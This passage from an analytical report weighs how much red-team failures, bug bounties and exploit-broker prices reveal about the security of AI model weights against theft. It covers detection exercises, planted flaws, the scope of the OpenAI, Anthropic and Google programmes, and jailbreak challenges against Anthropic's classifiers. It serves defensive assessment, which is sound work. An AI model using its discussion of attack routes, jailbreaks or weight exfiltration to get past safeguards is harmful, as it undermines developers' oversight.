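Red teams have the same problem with difficult routes. If a developer's one open route is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a team finds an easy route 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, d for one team is 50%. Four such teams would almost certainly find an easy route but would have only a 34% chance of finding a hard one. Their combined d is 67%, so their failure would reduce a 60% chance that a route is open to about 33%. If the teams were fully independent, their combined d would be about 94%, and the 60% would fall to 9%.

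The developer would do better to hire testers with different skills. A hardware specialist, a former intelligence officer and someone who knows the cluster software may together cover more attack routes than four teams of web-application testers.

### Details that make a failure worth more

The update formula uses only the fact that the testers failed. A record of how they failed may lower the estimate much further, or raise it. CISA's team at the infrastructure operator had a workable plan but ran out of time, and an account of that plan should raise the estimate that a patient attacker could succeed.

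Testers should log the furthest point they reached on each route, what stopped them there and what they would have tried next. A login check that blocked one account is good evidence about that check, but running out of time is not evidence of any defence. If the rules of engagement required the testers to stop at the folder that holds the weights, their failure to copy the file is almost meaningless.

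The best reason for testers to fail is often that the defenders stopped them, because good monitoring can catch a thief who uses a route nobody has thought of. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated*, describes a 2026 exercise in which a water utility's defenders shut CISA's team out of the network. The team restarted from inside and reached a gateway to the network that controls the industrial equipment, where the defenders noticed it again and isolated the machine. Detecting the team both at the network's edge and deep inside it is much better evidence than detecting it once. But Starks also reports that the utility had no process for cancelling stolen access tokens, so isolating a machine might not have shut out a thief who had already copied one.

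Detection times are also hard to interpret without knowing how quiet the testers were. At the federal agency, CISA's team first imitated a sophisticated state and went unnoticed. After meeting its first objectives, it began using the tools of a wider range of attackers, many of them less skilled, to get the defenders' attention. CISA reports that the team also left the system logs in place so the defenders could investigate. An AI developer could ask its testers to become steadily noisier until somebody reacts. The developer would then know roughly how careful a thief has to be to go unnoticed, which a single undetected intrusion or quick detection cannot show.

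Planting one weakness can expose careless testers, and planting several comes closest to directly measuring s, the chance that testers find a flaw within scope. If they find six out of ten, s is about 60% for flaws of that kind, though with such a small sample the true figure could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. This uncertainty hardly matters if the scope covers only 40% of the likely routes, because the testers' failure would then lower a 60% chance that a usable route to the weights exists to somewhere between 49% and 57%. In that case, the developer should spend any additional money on widening the scope rather than on planting more flaws.

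The planted flaws have to be about as difficult as the ones a thief would use. An exercise in reviewing voting software shows one way to choose them. Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner deliberately added a bug to Pvote, a program designed to be as secure and easy to check as possible. According to Wagner's account, reproduced in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013), they picked a bug that election officials would not catch by casting sample ballots and checking the count. They warned the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie, but promised to answer honestly any factual question the reviewers could have checked themselves.

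The reviewers also knew that a marked region of 100 lines contained at least one bug. Penetration testers have a company to search and don't know whether there is anything to find. People who know that a flaw exists will probably look for longer, so the share they find likely overstates how well testers do under an ordinary contract. A developer could tell its testers that some of its tests contain planted flaws without saying which tests.

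Even a good score on planted flaws applies only to the kinds of flaw somebody thought to plant. It is easy to create excessive permissions and forgotten passwords on purpose, but not a zero-day in the serving software or an engineer who has started taking money from a foreign government.

### How to read "the red team did not obtain the weights"

Someone who meets this sentence in a developer's report should ask:

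- **Which attacker were the testers imitating?** The failure counts only against thieves with similar skill, money and access.
- **Which copies could they attack, and by which routes?** The answer gives a rough value for c, and c is the most that d can be when there is one open route.
- **What stopped them?** A control, the defenders, the calendar and the rules of engagement have very different implications.
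- **What does "obtain" mean?** Testers who could have opened the file but had orders not to copy it did not obtain the weights. Nor did testers who copied an encrypted file, or left with a tenth of it.
- **What would they have done with another month?** A specific plan is bad news, while a list of vague ideas is mildly reassuring.
- **Who knew about the test, and did they behave as usual?** The alert records for an ordinary month provide a comparison.
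- **How good were the testers at finding flaws that somebody had planted?** If nobody planted any, the reader has to guess s from the testers' reputation.
- **Was this the only test?** If five teams tried and one succeeded, the sentence is true of the other four.
- **What has changed since?** A new cluster, a new cloud partner or a new model may have opened a route that did not exist during the test.

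If the developer answers none of these questions, a cautious reader might put d between 0.1 and 0.3. A reader who put the chance that a thief could reach the weights at 60% before the announcement should then lower it to between 51% and 57%.

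## What the public bug bounties of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cover

A public bug bounty can attract far more people than a developer could hire for a red team, including some with skills the developer would not have thought to look for. But participants usually have to stop long before they could reach the weights.

Each of the three companies runs separate programmes for different kinds of problem. They change the terms often, so the dates matter.

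| Programme and date | Covers | Leaves out | Top payment | Would it accept a path to weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security (scope April 2023, payments November 2026) | ChatGPT, the API, Codex, exposed access keys, some third-party services | Content of the models' answers | $172,000 with bonuses | Yes, if the path runs through a listed product |
| OpenAI safety (March 2026) | Hijacked agents, exposed proprietary information, evasion of account bans | Jailbreaks | $7,500 | It would probably pass the report to the security programme |
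| OpenAI biology (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks of the biology safeguards | Everything else | $50,000 | No |
| Anthropic jailbreaks (May 2025) | Universal jailbreaks of its classifiers | Flaws in infrastructure | $25,000 | No |
| Google websites and apps (February 2025) | Services that handle sensitive user data, including deepmind.com | Suppliers' systems, recent acquisitions, offices, deception of staff | $151,515 | Yes, as a break-in to a server |
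| Google AI products (October 2025) | Search, Gemini, Gmail, Drive and similar products | Jailbreaks | $30,000 | Yes, as "model theft" |
| Google Cloud (scope March 2025, top payment November 2026) | Cloud products and the production systems beneath them | Customers' own applications, suppliers' systems, deception of staff | $250,000 | Yes, if the flaw is Google's |

### Where a report about weights would go

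OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 with payments of $200 to $20,000 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The targets included the API and some corporate services run by third parties, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. OpenAI raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025. In November 2026 it added bonuses that can bring the total to $172,000, though the base payment for a critical flaw in a core product is normally at most $30,000, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

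If an outsider found a way to reach the model weights through ChatGPT, OpenAI would almost certainly treat the flaw as critical. The bounty programme is unlikely to uncover a badly protected checkpoint on a research cluster, because it is organised around products and outsiders have no permitted way to reach the cluster.

In 2023, OpenAI declared the content of prompts and answers "strictly out of scope" unless it had a verifiable effect on the security of a listed service, TechTarget reported. Prompts that only make a model say something offensive therefore earn nothing. The exception matters for weight security because it should cover a prompt that makes a serving machine run the attacker's code.

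When OpenAI (2026) launched its safety bounty on 25 March, the scope included "Vulnerabilities that expose other OpenAI proprietary information". Weights fit that description, but OpenAI sends flaws that let people reach data beyond their permissions to the security bounty. The safety bounty therefore probably covers cases where a product reveals information, for example in a model's answer. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reported a top payment of $7,500, which also suggests that OpenAI did not design the safety bounty for weight theft.

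OpenAI's biology bounty is model red-teaming. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty, which had covered only GPT-5.5, into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past the safeguards on every question in a set challenge. Applicants whom OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Anthropic also handles infrastructure flaws and jailbreaks separately. It takes reports of infrastructure flaws under a disclosure policy and pays bounties for jailbreaks that get past its classifiers. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in August 2024 and up to $25,000 in May 2025. Neither offer is evidence about whether its model weights could be stolen. Before treating Anthropic's handling of infrastructure reports as such evidence, a reader would need to check whether the current rules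 let outsiders test any system that can read the weights.

Google's bug bounty rules explicitly mention weights. In its first criteria for AI flaws, Google (2023) accepted attacks that extract "the exact architecture or weights of a confidential/proprietary model". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* still used the same wording in March 2025. This excludes attacks that recover the weights only approximately and attacks on models that aren't confidential.

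The word "exact" excludes more than it seems to. It rules out distillation and, read literally, a thief's compressed copy of the weights.

Google replaced these criteria in October 2025 with a dedicated AI programme, which kept model theft in scope. It pays up to $5,000 for model theft and $20,000 for making a leading product take harmful actions, according to McDade (2025), *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. The $5,000 looks very low for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but a finder might receive more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that a single panel now judges AI reports and awards the highest payment that applies. Someone who reached weights by running code on one of Google's most sensitive servers could therefore claim the reward for compromising the server, which was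 $101,010 in early 2025, or 50% more for an exceptional report.

Google would probably pay much less for a path that involves only a mistaken permission. Its main programme pays for flaws that affect the confidentiality or integrity of user data, and weights aren't user data. In February 2025, it offered up to $50,000 for a logic flaw that exposed the most sensitive personal information, and up to $13,337 for one that exposed "other data/systems". Google pays $500 for security problems that are not technical flaws, and gives the example of an employee who accidentally shares a confidential document with the public. A folder of weights that a Google researcher accidentally left open to the public might fall into that category, although the panel can always decide to pay more.

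Google's cloud programme also matters to other developers, because it pays outsiders to find flaws in the shared systems that customers' own tests usually leave out. In November 2026 Google added a $250,000 "Root-in-Cloud" reward for researchers who show full administrative control over arbitrary customers' projects (Arghire, 2026, *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*). Such a flaw could expose the weights of any developer that keeps them on Google's cloud, and Anthropic rents computing there.

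To qualify for the reward, an attack must also work without leaked, phished or stolen credentials, social engineering, any action by a user, or an existing foothold in the victim's project, according to *Google Cloud raises top bug bounty to USD $250,000* (Sugue, 2026). A thief could use any of these, so the reward provides evidence about one difficult route of attack and none about a dishonest Google employee or a customer's stolen password.

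### Why the search stops at the door

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a public chatbot that lets them run a command on the machine behind it. That machine may hold usable weights, or a credential that gives access to where they are stored. The researcher wants to know which it holds, as does anyone who later reads the bounty's record as evidence about weight security.

Google asks researchers for a report "as soon as you have discovered a potential security issue". They may target only their own accounts and may never try to access anyone else's data. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contain the same requirements. OpenAI's original 2023 rules told participants who found confidential OpenAI data to stop testing, report it at once and delete any copies. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, OpenAI's safety bounty follows the rules of its security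 bounty, and researchers who need a victim's account must use a test account of their own.

So finding the first flaw would not normally break the rules, but using it to reach the weights would. This is sensible for the company, which can have its own staff investigate the remaining steps. But outsiders then see only an entry such as "code execution on a server, critical, fixed", and can't tell how close the server was to the weights. Like an external penetration test, a bounty mostly helps estimate the chance that an outsider gets in.

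Google's payment rules, by contrast, give researchers a slight incentive to go further, because the panel rewards the impact that a report demonstrates. Google reduces this incentive by promising to consider a flaw's maximum impact and to pay well even when the reporter couldn't fully analyse it. But Google keeps complete discretion over the amount, so a cautious researcher has to trust the panel to keep that promise.

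Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's internal code repositories in July 2026, which is further than most bounty participants get. A thief would have searched the repositories for passwords and for descriptions of where the weights were. OpenAI could do the same search, but outsiders don't know the results of any such search.

Outsiders know about the Hacktron case only because Hacktron published it. How often researchers publish their findings depends on each programme's disclosure rules. Google asks researchers for reasonable notice before they publish, and normally doesn't pay for reports submitted through a broker. In 2023, OpenAI asked researchers to keep details confidential until it authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. The biology bounty's non-disclosure agreement could keep a successful jailbreak secret permanently.

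### What the counts and payments reveal

OpenAI's first bug bounty uncovered 14 flaws within 24 hours, according to Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*. Hundreds of people had signed up. Such a burst is normal when a company first opens a bounty to the public, because the easy flaws are still there to find. It suggests that outsiders were paying attention and that the company was responding to reports, but it is weak evidence about weight security, since the flaws could all have concerned customer accounts.

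Bounty payments give some idea of where researchers look for flaws. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that researchers had earned more than $430,000 for flaws in Google's AI products by October 2025. Google had been paying for such flaws under its AI criteria for two years, so this averages roughly $215,000 a year. Google paid $17 million across all its programmes in 2025, so AI products seem to have earned researchers only a little over 1% of the money, though the periods don't match exactly. The AI total also doesn't separate flaws that would let an attacker steal model weights from flaws that would let one hijack an email assistant.

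Response times are also somewhat informative. A company that decides on reports within hours has people reading them, and a report of a real path to the weights would probably not wait a month. But response times usually measure how soon someone accepts or rejects a report, and the repair may take much longer.

The larger gap is that failed searches go unrecorded. If a programme records no path to the weights in a year, there may have been none, or researchers may not have been allowed to test the systems where one could exist. Private programmes add to the uncertainty, because the company may have paid for such a finding without publishing it.

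Companies could fill part of the gap by publishing counts of duplicate reports. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, so its payment totals leave out later reports of the same flaw, which help to show how much remains to be found. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for estimating the chance that the next valid report describes a new flaw. It divides the number of flaws reported exactly once by the total number of valid reports. If a programme receives 200 valid reports of 120 different flaws, and 80 of those flaws are reported only once, the chance is about 80/200, or 40%, so outside researchers would still have many flaws to find.

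Repairs distort this estimate. If the company fixes a flaw the day after the first report, nobody else can find it, so the programme will have few duplicates however thoroughly people have searched. Using AI distorts the estimate in the opposite direction, because a hundred people who point the same model at the same website may all report the same ten flaws but not an eleventh that the model tends to miss. The estimate can also cover only flaws that participants are able and permitted to reach.

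Anthropic's jailbreak bounties are better documented. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype of its classifiers, and that none found a universal jailbreak. At 40 hours a week, that is about 75 person-weeks, roughly twice the effort assumed earlier for a minimum-length threat-led test. Because Anthropic published the number of people and hours, readers can give the participants' failure some weight.

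That result is still limited evidence. The classifiers had looked very strong after 75 person-weeks of testing, but Anthropic then opened a week-long public challenge against a newer version that refused fewer harmless questions, and a different group got through it within days. Of the 339 participants, four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The system and the rules had changed, so this was not a repeat of the first test. A developer that published the same figures for attempts to steal a dummy file of weights would provide much better evidence than any payment total.

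### How AI-written reports changed the programmes in 2026

AI models made it easy to produce a report that looks like a security researcher wrote it. In March 2026, Google warned of a surge in AI-generated reports, some of which described flaws that did not exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). By July, the software platform GitHub had split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one after a similar surge (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

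On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty. It blamed "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid". Engineers and volunteer maintainers had to review the reports, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). The programme began in 2022 and covers Google's open-source software, such as the programming language Go and Protocol Buffers, a format for exchanging data between programs.

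Google's pause of its open-source bug bounty is narrower than some headlines suggested. Poireault (2026) notes in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that Google still accepts reports about the supply chain, such as a badly configured code repository, and that other programmes handle flaws in open-source projects closely tied to its cloud or AI products. Google has not announced when the pause will end and has promised only an update in the first quarter of 2027.

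This change affects weight security indirectly, because many companies build their systems partly from free software libraries. A researcher who finds a flaw in one of Google's libraries now has less reason to spend a week proving it, while a thief has as much reason as before to work on the same flaw.

Google also changed its rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser, cutting them in May and partly reversing the cuts on 13 October. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the base payment for a memory corruption flaw, in which a program writes data where it shouldn't, quadrupled to $2,000, and that certain high-impact flaws can earn $20,000. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the new focus as complex memory safety flaws. Like Google, OpenAI is moving money away from what anyone with a chatbot can produce.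 Since its November changes, it pays more for a high-quality report, and says that a reliable demonstration of the flaw helps its engineers develop a fix.

Google Cloud's experience suggests that report counts from this period are a poor measure of outside scrutiny. According to Sugue, automated tools increased the number of reports it received, but the number of valid ones stayed stable for 18 months. If a programme went from 500 reports a year to 2,000, with 100 valid in both cases, the developer could announce that outside scrutiny had quadrupled. But its staff would be reading 1,900 invalid reports instead of 400, and might take longer to notice an important one.

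A stable number of valid reports could mean that the systems have few flaws left that outsiders can find, that AI-assisted newcomers have replaced skilled people who gave up, or that reviewers can confirm only so many flaws a month. Good researchers, including Hacktron's, have also gained from AI. If a programme published its valid reports by type and severity, readers could see whether difficult findings were rising while the total stayed flat.

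### Whether outsiders should test weight storage

Companies have good reasons to keep weight storage out of a public bounty. If strangers may attack it, defenders have to work out whether each intruder is a participant or a thief, and a thief who is caught can claim to be a participant. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI wrote its rules of engagement partly to separate good-faith hacking from malicious attacks, which is easy when nobody has permission to touch the storage. A mistake would also be permanent, because the company could not ensure that a participant who copied the weights to prove a vulnerability had deleted every copy. And after 2026, no company would want to sort through thousands of invented reports about its most sensitive system.

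Bounty researchers are the people best placed to find an unexpected route, but they are forbidden to follow it. They earn money by succeeding, and a developer can invite many more of them than it could put on a red team. A commissioned red team can follow such a route, but the developer chooses that team and pays it by the day.

A private programme could keep most of this advantage. OpenAI already screens applicants for its biology bounty and binds them to secrecy. It could admit perhaps 20 researchers on similar terms, check their identities and backgrounds more thoroughly, and give each an ordinary employee's access and a dummy file to steal. The real weights would be off limits to them, and staff would monitor their accounts throughout. Researchers would earn the full reward for getting the dummy file out of the network and part of it for getting halfway.

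Vetting is the weak point, because twenty outsiders would learn how the company guards its weights. Any of them could later sell that knowledge, and a foreign intelligence service would be willing to supply a qualified applicant. The company could limit the damage by giving each researcher a different part of the system, although they would then miss routes that cross from one part to another. It would also have to pay for hours as well as successes. Otherwise the researchers would try the easy routes, give up when those failed, and leave no record of how hard they had looked.

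The risk seems worth taking for a developer that already gives hundreds of employees standing access to its weights, because 20 closely watched outsiders with access only to a dummy add little risk. If a developer has cut access to a handful of people, the same 20 would add substantially to the risk, and a small commissioned team is probably the better choice.

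## Comparing bounty payments with the prices exploit brokers pay

Exploit brokers buy working attacks on software and resell them, mostly to governments. Some advertise payments of up to $20 million, while OpenAI's security bounty pays at most $172,000. But brokers and bounty programmes buy different things, and neither price directly measures how hard it would be to steal a model's weights.

### The cost to break a system

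Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Because the measure depends on the cheapest route, a very secure login page can't raise it above $20,000 if an engineer would sell a password for that amount. As a rule of thumb, a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money, provided the thief can't reuse the attack ten or more times. Weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce would need a far higher cost to break than any bounty now pays.

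Schechter proposed using rewards to measure this cost. If somebody claims a reward, the cost to break was no higher than the reward, because a criminal could have bought the same flaw from that person for the same money. If the company pays for every flaw, repairs each one and eventually receives no more reports, the cost is at least the reward, because anyone who could find another flaw for less would have reported it. The company can avoid overpaying by starting with a low reward and raising it. Testers who could find a flaw cheaply can't safely wait for a higher reward, since somebody else may report the flaw first.

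The upper limit assumes that the finder would have sold to a criminal. Wiz accepted $30,000 at a hacking contest for its NVIDIA container flaw, but a security firm that depends on its reputation is very unlikely to have sold the flaw to a criminal at that price. The lower limit assumes that many people look for flaws and that the flaws run out. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a piece of software at a constant rate for years, in which case the reports may never stop.

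Böhme's *A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* sets out criteria for comparing four types of market that put a price on insecurity: bounties, brokers, insurance and "exploit derivatives". A derivative might pay $100 if somebody publicly breaks a product by a certain date. If it trades at $30, traders put the chance at roughly 30%, which is closer to what someone judging weight security wants to know than any bounty amount. But a theft of weights might never become public, and an employee could bet on a theft and then help carry it out.

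### What each buyer offers

Pogorelec reports that when OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026, the midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. The table compares the new maximums with Apple's and Google's, and with the offers of Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compiled Crowdfense's price list, which dates from 2024 and was still online in April 2026.

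| Target | Top reward for reporting it | Crowdfense's offer |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, with no action by the user | $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses (Apple, November 2025) | $5 million to $7 million |
| Android phone, with no action by the user | $1.5 million if the attacker keeps control permanently, $750,000 otherwise (Google, May 2026, Pixel phones only) | $5 million |
| Chrome on a desktop computer, complete attack | $250,000 (Google, May 2026) | $1.5 million |
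| Core OpenAI product | $30,000 for a critical flaw, $100,000 for an exceptional one, $172,000 with bonuses (November 2026) | None published |

Apple announced its figures before the November start. Google's figures come from Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million* and Android Authority (2026). SC Magazine reports that Crowdfense offered $3 million to $5 million for attacks on iMessage and WhatsApp.

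Other brokers advertise higher prices. Operation Zero, a Russian firm, raised its top offer for phone attacks from $200,000 to $20 million, according to SecurityWeek, and a newer firm called Advanced Security Solutions has matched it. *New zero-day startup offers $20 million* reports that Zerodium offered up to $1 million for an iPhone attack in 2015 and that Crowdfense offered $3 million three years later. The article attributes the recent increases to higher demand and to phones becoming harder to attack.

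These are advertised prices, and a broker can advertise $20 million without ever paying it. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks the evidence for such prices and places broker lists near the bottom because they are only offers. It ranks press reports of actual payments higher, such as the report that the security firm Azimuth received $900,000 for unlocking the iPhone of a San Bernardino attacker. Ordinary flaws also cost much less than the headline offers. The head of EquiStamp, a firm that evaluates AI models, told Axios that a single zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). OpenAI's $100,000 bounty for an exceptional finding doesn't look low compared with that range.

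A high price is also poor evidence that an attack was expensive to develop. In October 2026, Google paid its record Chrome reward of $250,000 to the security firm XBOW, whose researchers had used an OpenAI model to build a complete attack in six days (Cubbins, 2026, *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*). Five people working for six days at $2,000 a day each would cost $60,000, plus the model's fees. Crowdfense lists such an attack at $1.5 million.

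### Why brokers don't list one company's servers

Brokers mostly want attacks on products that millions of people use. Apple counts more than 2.35 billion active devices, so a broker can resell one iPhone attack to several governments, each with many targets. A flaw in OpenAI's servers works against one company, and it stops working everywhere once that company repairs it. OpenAI took about 14 hours from the first report to close its side of the route that Hacktron's researchers found, rootxharsh and colleagues write. Someone might therefore pay for such a flaw even though no price is published. An intelligence service would probably have its own staff or a contractor look for one.

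Attacks on mass-market products still threaten an AI developer, because its engineers carry phones, use browsers and rely on firewalls made by other companies. OpenAI's bounty pays nothing for a flaw in an iPhone. But a thief who controls an engineer's phone may be able to read messages and approve logins, so Apple's reward is better evidence than OpenAI's about that route. The buyer can also reuse the attack, so a $5 million attack used on 50 people before Apple finds out costs $100,000 per person.

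Crowdfense offers less for exploits in products closer to the weights. TrendAI's compilation of its offers lists $100,000 for taking control of a Cisco or Fortinet firewall, $100,000 for going from an ordinary account to full control of a Linux machine, and $500,000 for escaping from a virtual machine on VMware's or Microsoft's software. If a developer uses those products, the three exploits would total $700,000 at these prices, which is within the $1 million that RAND assumes for a criminal gang. The gang would have trouble buying them, because Crowdfense sells to institutional clients and presumably charges more than it pays. A state could buy from Crowdfense and afford the markup. The compilation lists no price for exploits in the software that trains or serves models.

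TrendAI argues that attacks on firewalls and similar equipment are underpriced for the access they give, making them cheap enough for states to use freely. TrendAI has an interest in this argument because it sells security products and runs its own programme for buying flaws, but its price comparison is useful. The broker Crowdfense offers about 20 to 40 times as much for a phone attack as TrendAI's Pwn2Own contests have paid, but only two to five times as much for an attack on a home or small-office router. Part of the premium is for secrecy, since Pwn2Own passes each flaw to the product's maker for repair. *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that participants in the Irish contest in October 2026 won more than $1.2 million, including $560,000 for attacks on Google's Pixel 10 phone. AI infrastructure and coding tools were also targets, so there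 is at least a small legal market for flaws in them.

### Whether bounty hunters find what thieves already hold

A bounty removes a flaw that a thief is keeping secret only if someone else finds and reports it. Two 2017 studies estimated how often this happens, and their headline figures differ by a factor of about three.

In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart examined just over 200 zero-day exploits that came from a private group and dated from 2002 to 2016. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a given stockpile within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris instead counted duplicate discoveries among more than 4,300 flaws in software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android. They concluded that 15% to 20% of flaws are found independently by at least two parties within a year.

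The difference matters to a thief whose attack needs three separate flaws, because the attack fails once somebody repairs any of them. If each flaw has a 5.7% chance of discovery in a year, the thief has about an 84% chance (0.943³) of keeping the attack for the year. If the chance of discovery is 20%, that falls to about 51%.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers could observe. Herr and colleagues used public records of flaws in software that many people search with similar tools, where duplicate discoveries are common. Ablon and Bogart's flaws came from skilled specialists who needed them to stay secret. They could count a rediscovery only when it became public, so they missed cases where two governments secretly held the same flaw.

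The age of the flaws probably matters too. Ablon and Bogart also found that about a quarter of the flaws became public within a year and a half of discovery, while another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. If the early disclosures came at a steady rate, about 17% of the flaws would become public each year, which is within Herr and colleagues' range. A stockpile built up over many years contains mostly flaws that have already escaped notice, so it loses a smaller share each year. If so, a bounty is fairly likely to catch a flaw that a thief found last month, but much less likely to catch one from a state's old collection.

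Both studies predate AI models that can find serious flaws, and there seems to be no comparable measurement for 2026. The indirect evidence is mixed. In OpenAI's company-wide sprint, 37% of the findings were duplicates, but the staff were probably using similar models. Hacktron's researchers made a kind of rediscovery when, with Claude's help, they found a flaw in an image-processing library. The library's maintainers had changed the faulty code the year before, but OpenAI's forum used a version without the fix. Anyone who gave a similar model the same software might have found the flaw too.

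On the other side, AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that different tools find different flaws and that each new model exposes some that earlier tools could not find. AISLE, a security company with a commercial interest in the answer, cites the rise in broker prices despite better tools, although higher demand would also raise prices. Rediscovery has probably become more common for flaws that a widely available model can find in public code. There is less reason to expect a change for a developer's private software, because outsiders can't give it to a model unless they have already stolen it.

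If bounty hunters and attackers mostly find different flaws, raising bounties will do little to reduce attackers' stock of them. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a model of the zero-day market in which price alone does not decide who gets the flaws. In the model, bounties help most with less mature software, and paying for better discovery tools reduces attackers' stock more efficiently than bounties do. HackerOne runs bounty programmes for other companies, so it had little to gain from the finding about tools. Most software that serves AI models is young, so a bounty that covered it should help.

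### One researcher's choice between reporting and selling

Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that a flaw is worth only the payoff its holder can expect from it. The expected payoff can be far below the advertised one.

Suppose a researcher has a complete attack on desktop Chrome. Reporting it would take two weeks, and she values her time at $10,000 a week. She thinks she has an 80% chance of getting Google's full $250,000, allowing for the risk that somebody has already reported the flaw or that the panel values it lower. Her expected gain is 0.8 × $250,000 − $20,000, or $180,000.

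A broker advertises $1.5 million for an exploit but offers the researcher $750,000. She needs ten weeks to make the attack reliable enough to sell, and she thinks the sale has a 50% chance of going through. If it does, she expects to collect 60% of the price, because brokers often pay in instalments that stop if the maker fixes the flaw. Her expected payment is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 × $750,000, or $225,000. Her time costs $100,000 and a lawyer costs $20,000. She also estimates a 2% chance of serious legal trouble that would cost her $2 million, so she subtracts another $40,000. That leaves an expected value of $65,000, and she reports the flaw to Google instead.

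At the full advertised price, the sale would be worth $290,000 to her and she would probably sell. The two choices would be worth the same to her at a price of about $1.13 million. All the inputs except the published prices are made up, but a bounty can compete with an offer several times its size. Some researchers would refuse to sell at any price, because they don't know whom the buyer will spy on.

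The legal risk depends on the buyer and on how the researcher found the flaw. Export controls and sanctions can make a sale to a foreign broker illegal. In October 2025, Peter Williams, a former manager at a US defence contractor's hacking business, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets after he sold eight of its exploit components to a Russian broker. He received about $1.3 million, or roughly $160,000 each, though stolen goods usually sell at a discount.

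A researcher can study Chrome on her own computer without breaking into anything, but testing an AI developer's servers outside the bounty's rules may be a crime even before she tries to sell what she finds. Selling a flaw to someone who plans to use it would add to her legal risk. OpenAI can therefore pay less than a phone maker and still attract reports from people who want to stay within the law, though its payments do nothing to deter a thief who already works for a government.

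Hacktron's researchers are very unlikely to have breached OpenAI's systems for the money. OpenAI paid them $6,500 on 1 September and noted that its bounty excluded testing of the forum they had entered through. They spent just under $3,000 on AI usage, according to *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026). If three people worked for three days at $2,000 a day each, the total cost, including AI usage, was about $21,000, more than three times the reward. OpenAI's November increase didn't apply to them because it covered only bounties awarded in the previous 30 days. They also gained publicity and later a working relationship with OpenAI, which the bounty amount doesn't reflect.

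By Schechter's reasoning, the case implies that reaching OpenAI's internal code that July cost at most roughly $21,000, not counting the months the team had already spent studying AI companies. That is about twice the budget RAND assumes for an opportunistic professional and a small fraction of a criminal gang's. The figure doesn't cover reaching the weights, because the researchers stopped at the code.

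### When nobody claims a high reward

Since 2020, Apple has offered rewards for defeating Gatekeeper, the part of its Mac operating system that screens new software. It has never received a report of a complete bypass that needs no action by the user. Apple responded by raising the reward to $100,000 "to drive deeper research", so it evidently did not regard the lack of claims as proof that no such bypass exists. It also offers $1 million for broad unauthorised access to iCloud accounts, which nobody has demonstrated either.

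A reward may go unclaimed because the flaw would cost more than the reward to find, because few people looked, because people doubted they would be paid, or because whoever found the flaw preferred to use it. Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million from November 2025. In December and January, an iMessage attack that required no action by the victim infected the iPhone of a member of a Serbian student movement with Pegasus spyware, according to The Hacker News' *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone* (2026). The attack may not have qualified for the reward, which requires the latest hardware and software, but somebody had a working attack of the kind Apple most wanted to buy and used it.

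An unclaimed bounty also can't show that an attack would cost more than the reward. Suppose that OpenAI's bounty covered every route to its weights, that many skilled people searched, and that nobody claimed the $100,000 for an exceptional finding. On Schechter's assumptions, stealing the weights would then cost at least $100,000. That is more than RAND's opportunistic professional could spend, but only a tenth of a criminal gang's budget and 1% of the budget for a standard state operation. To support a claim that its weights are secure against criminal gangs, a developer would have to offer at least $1 million.

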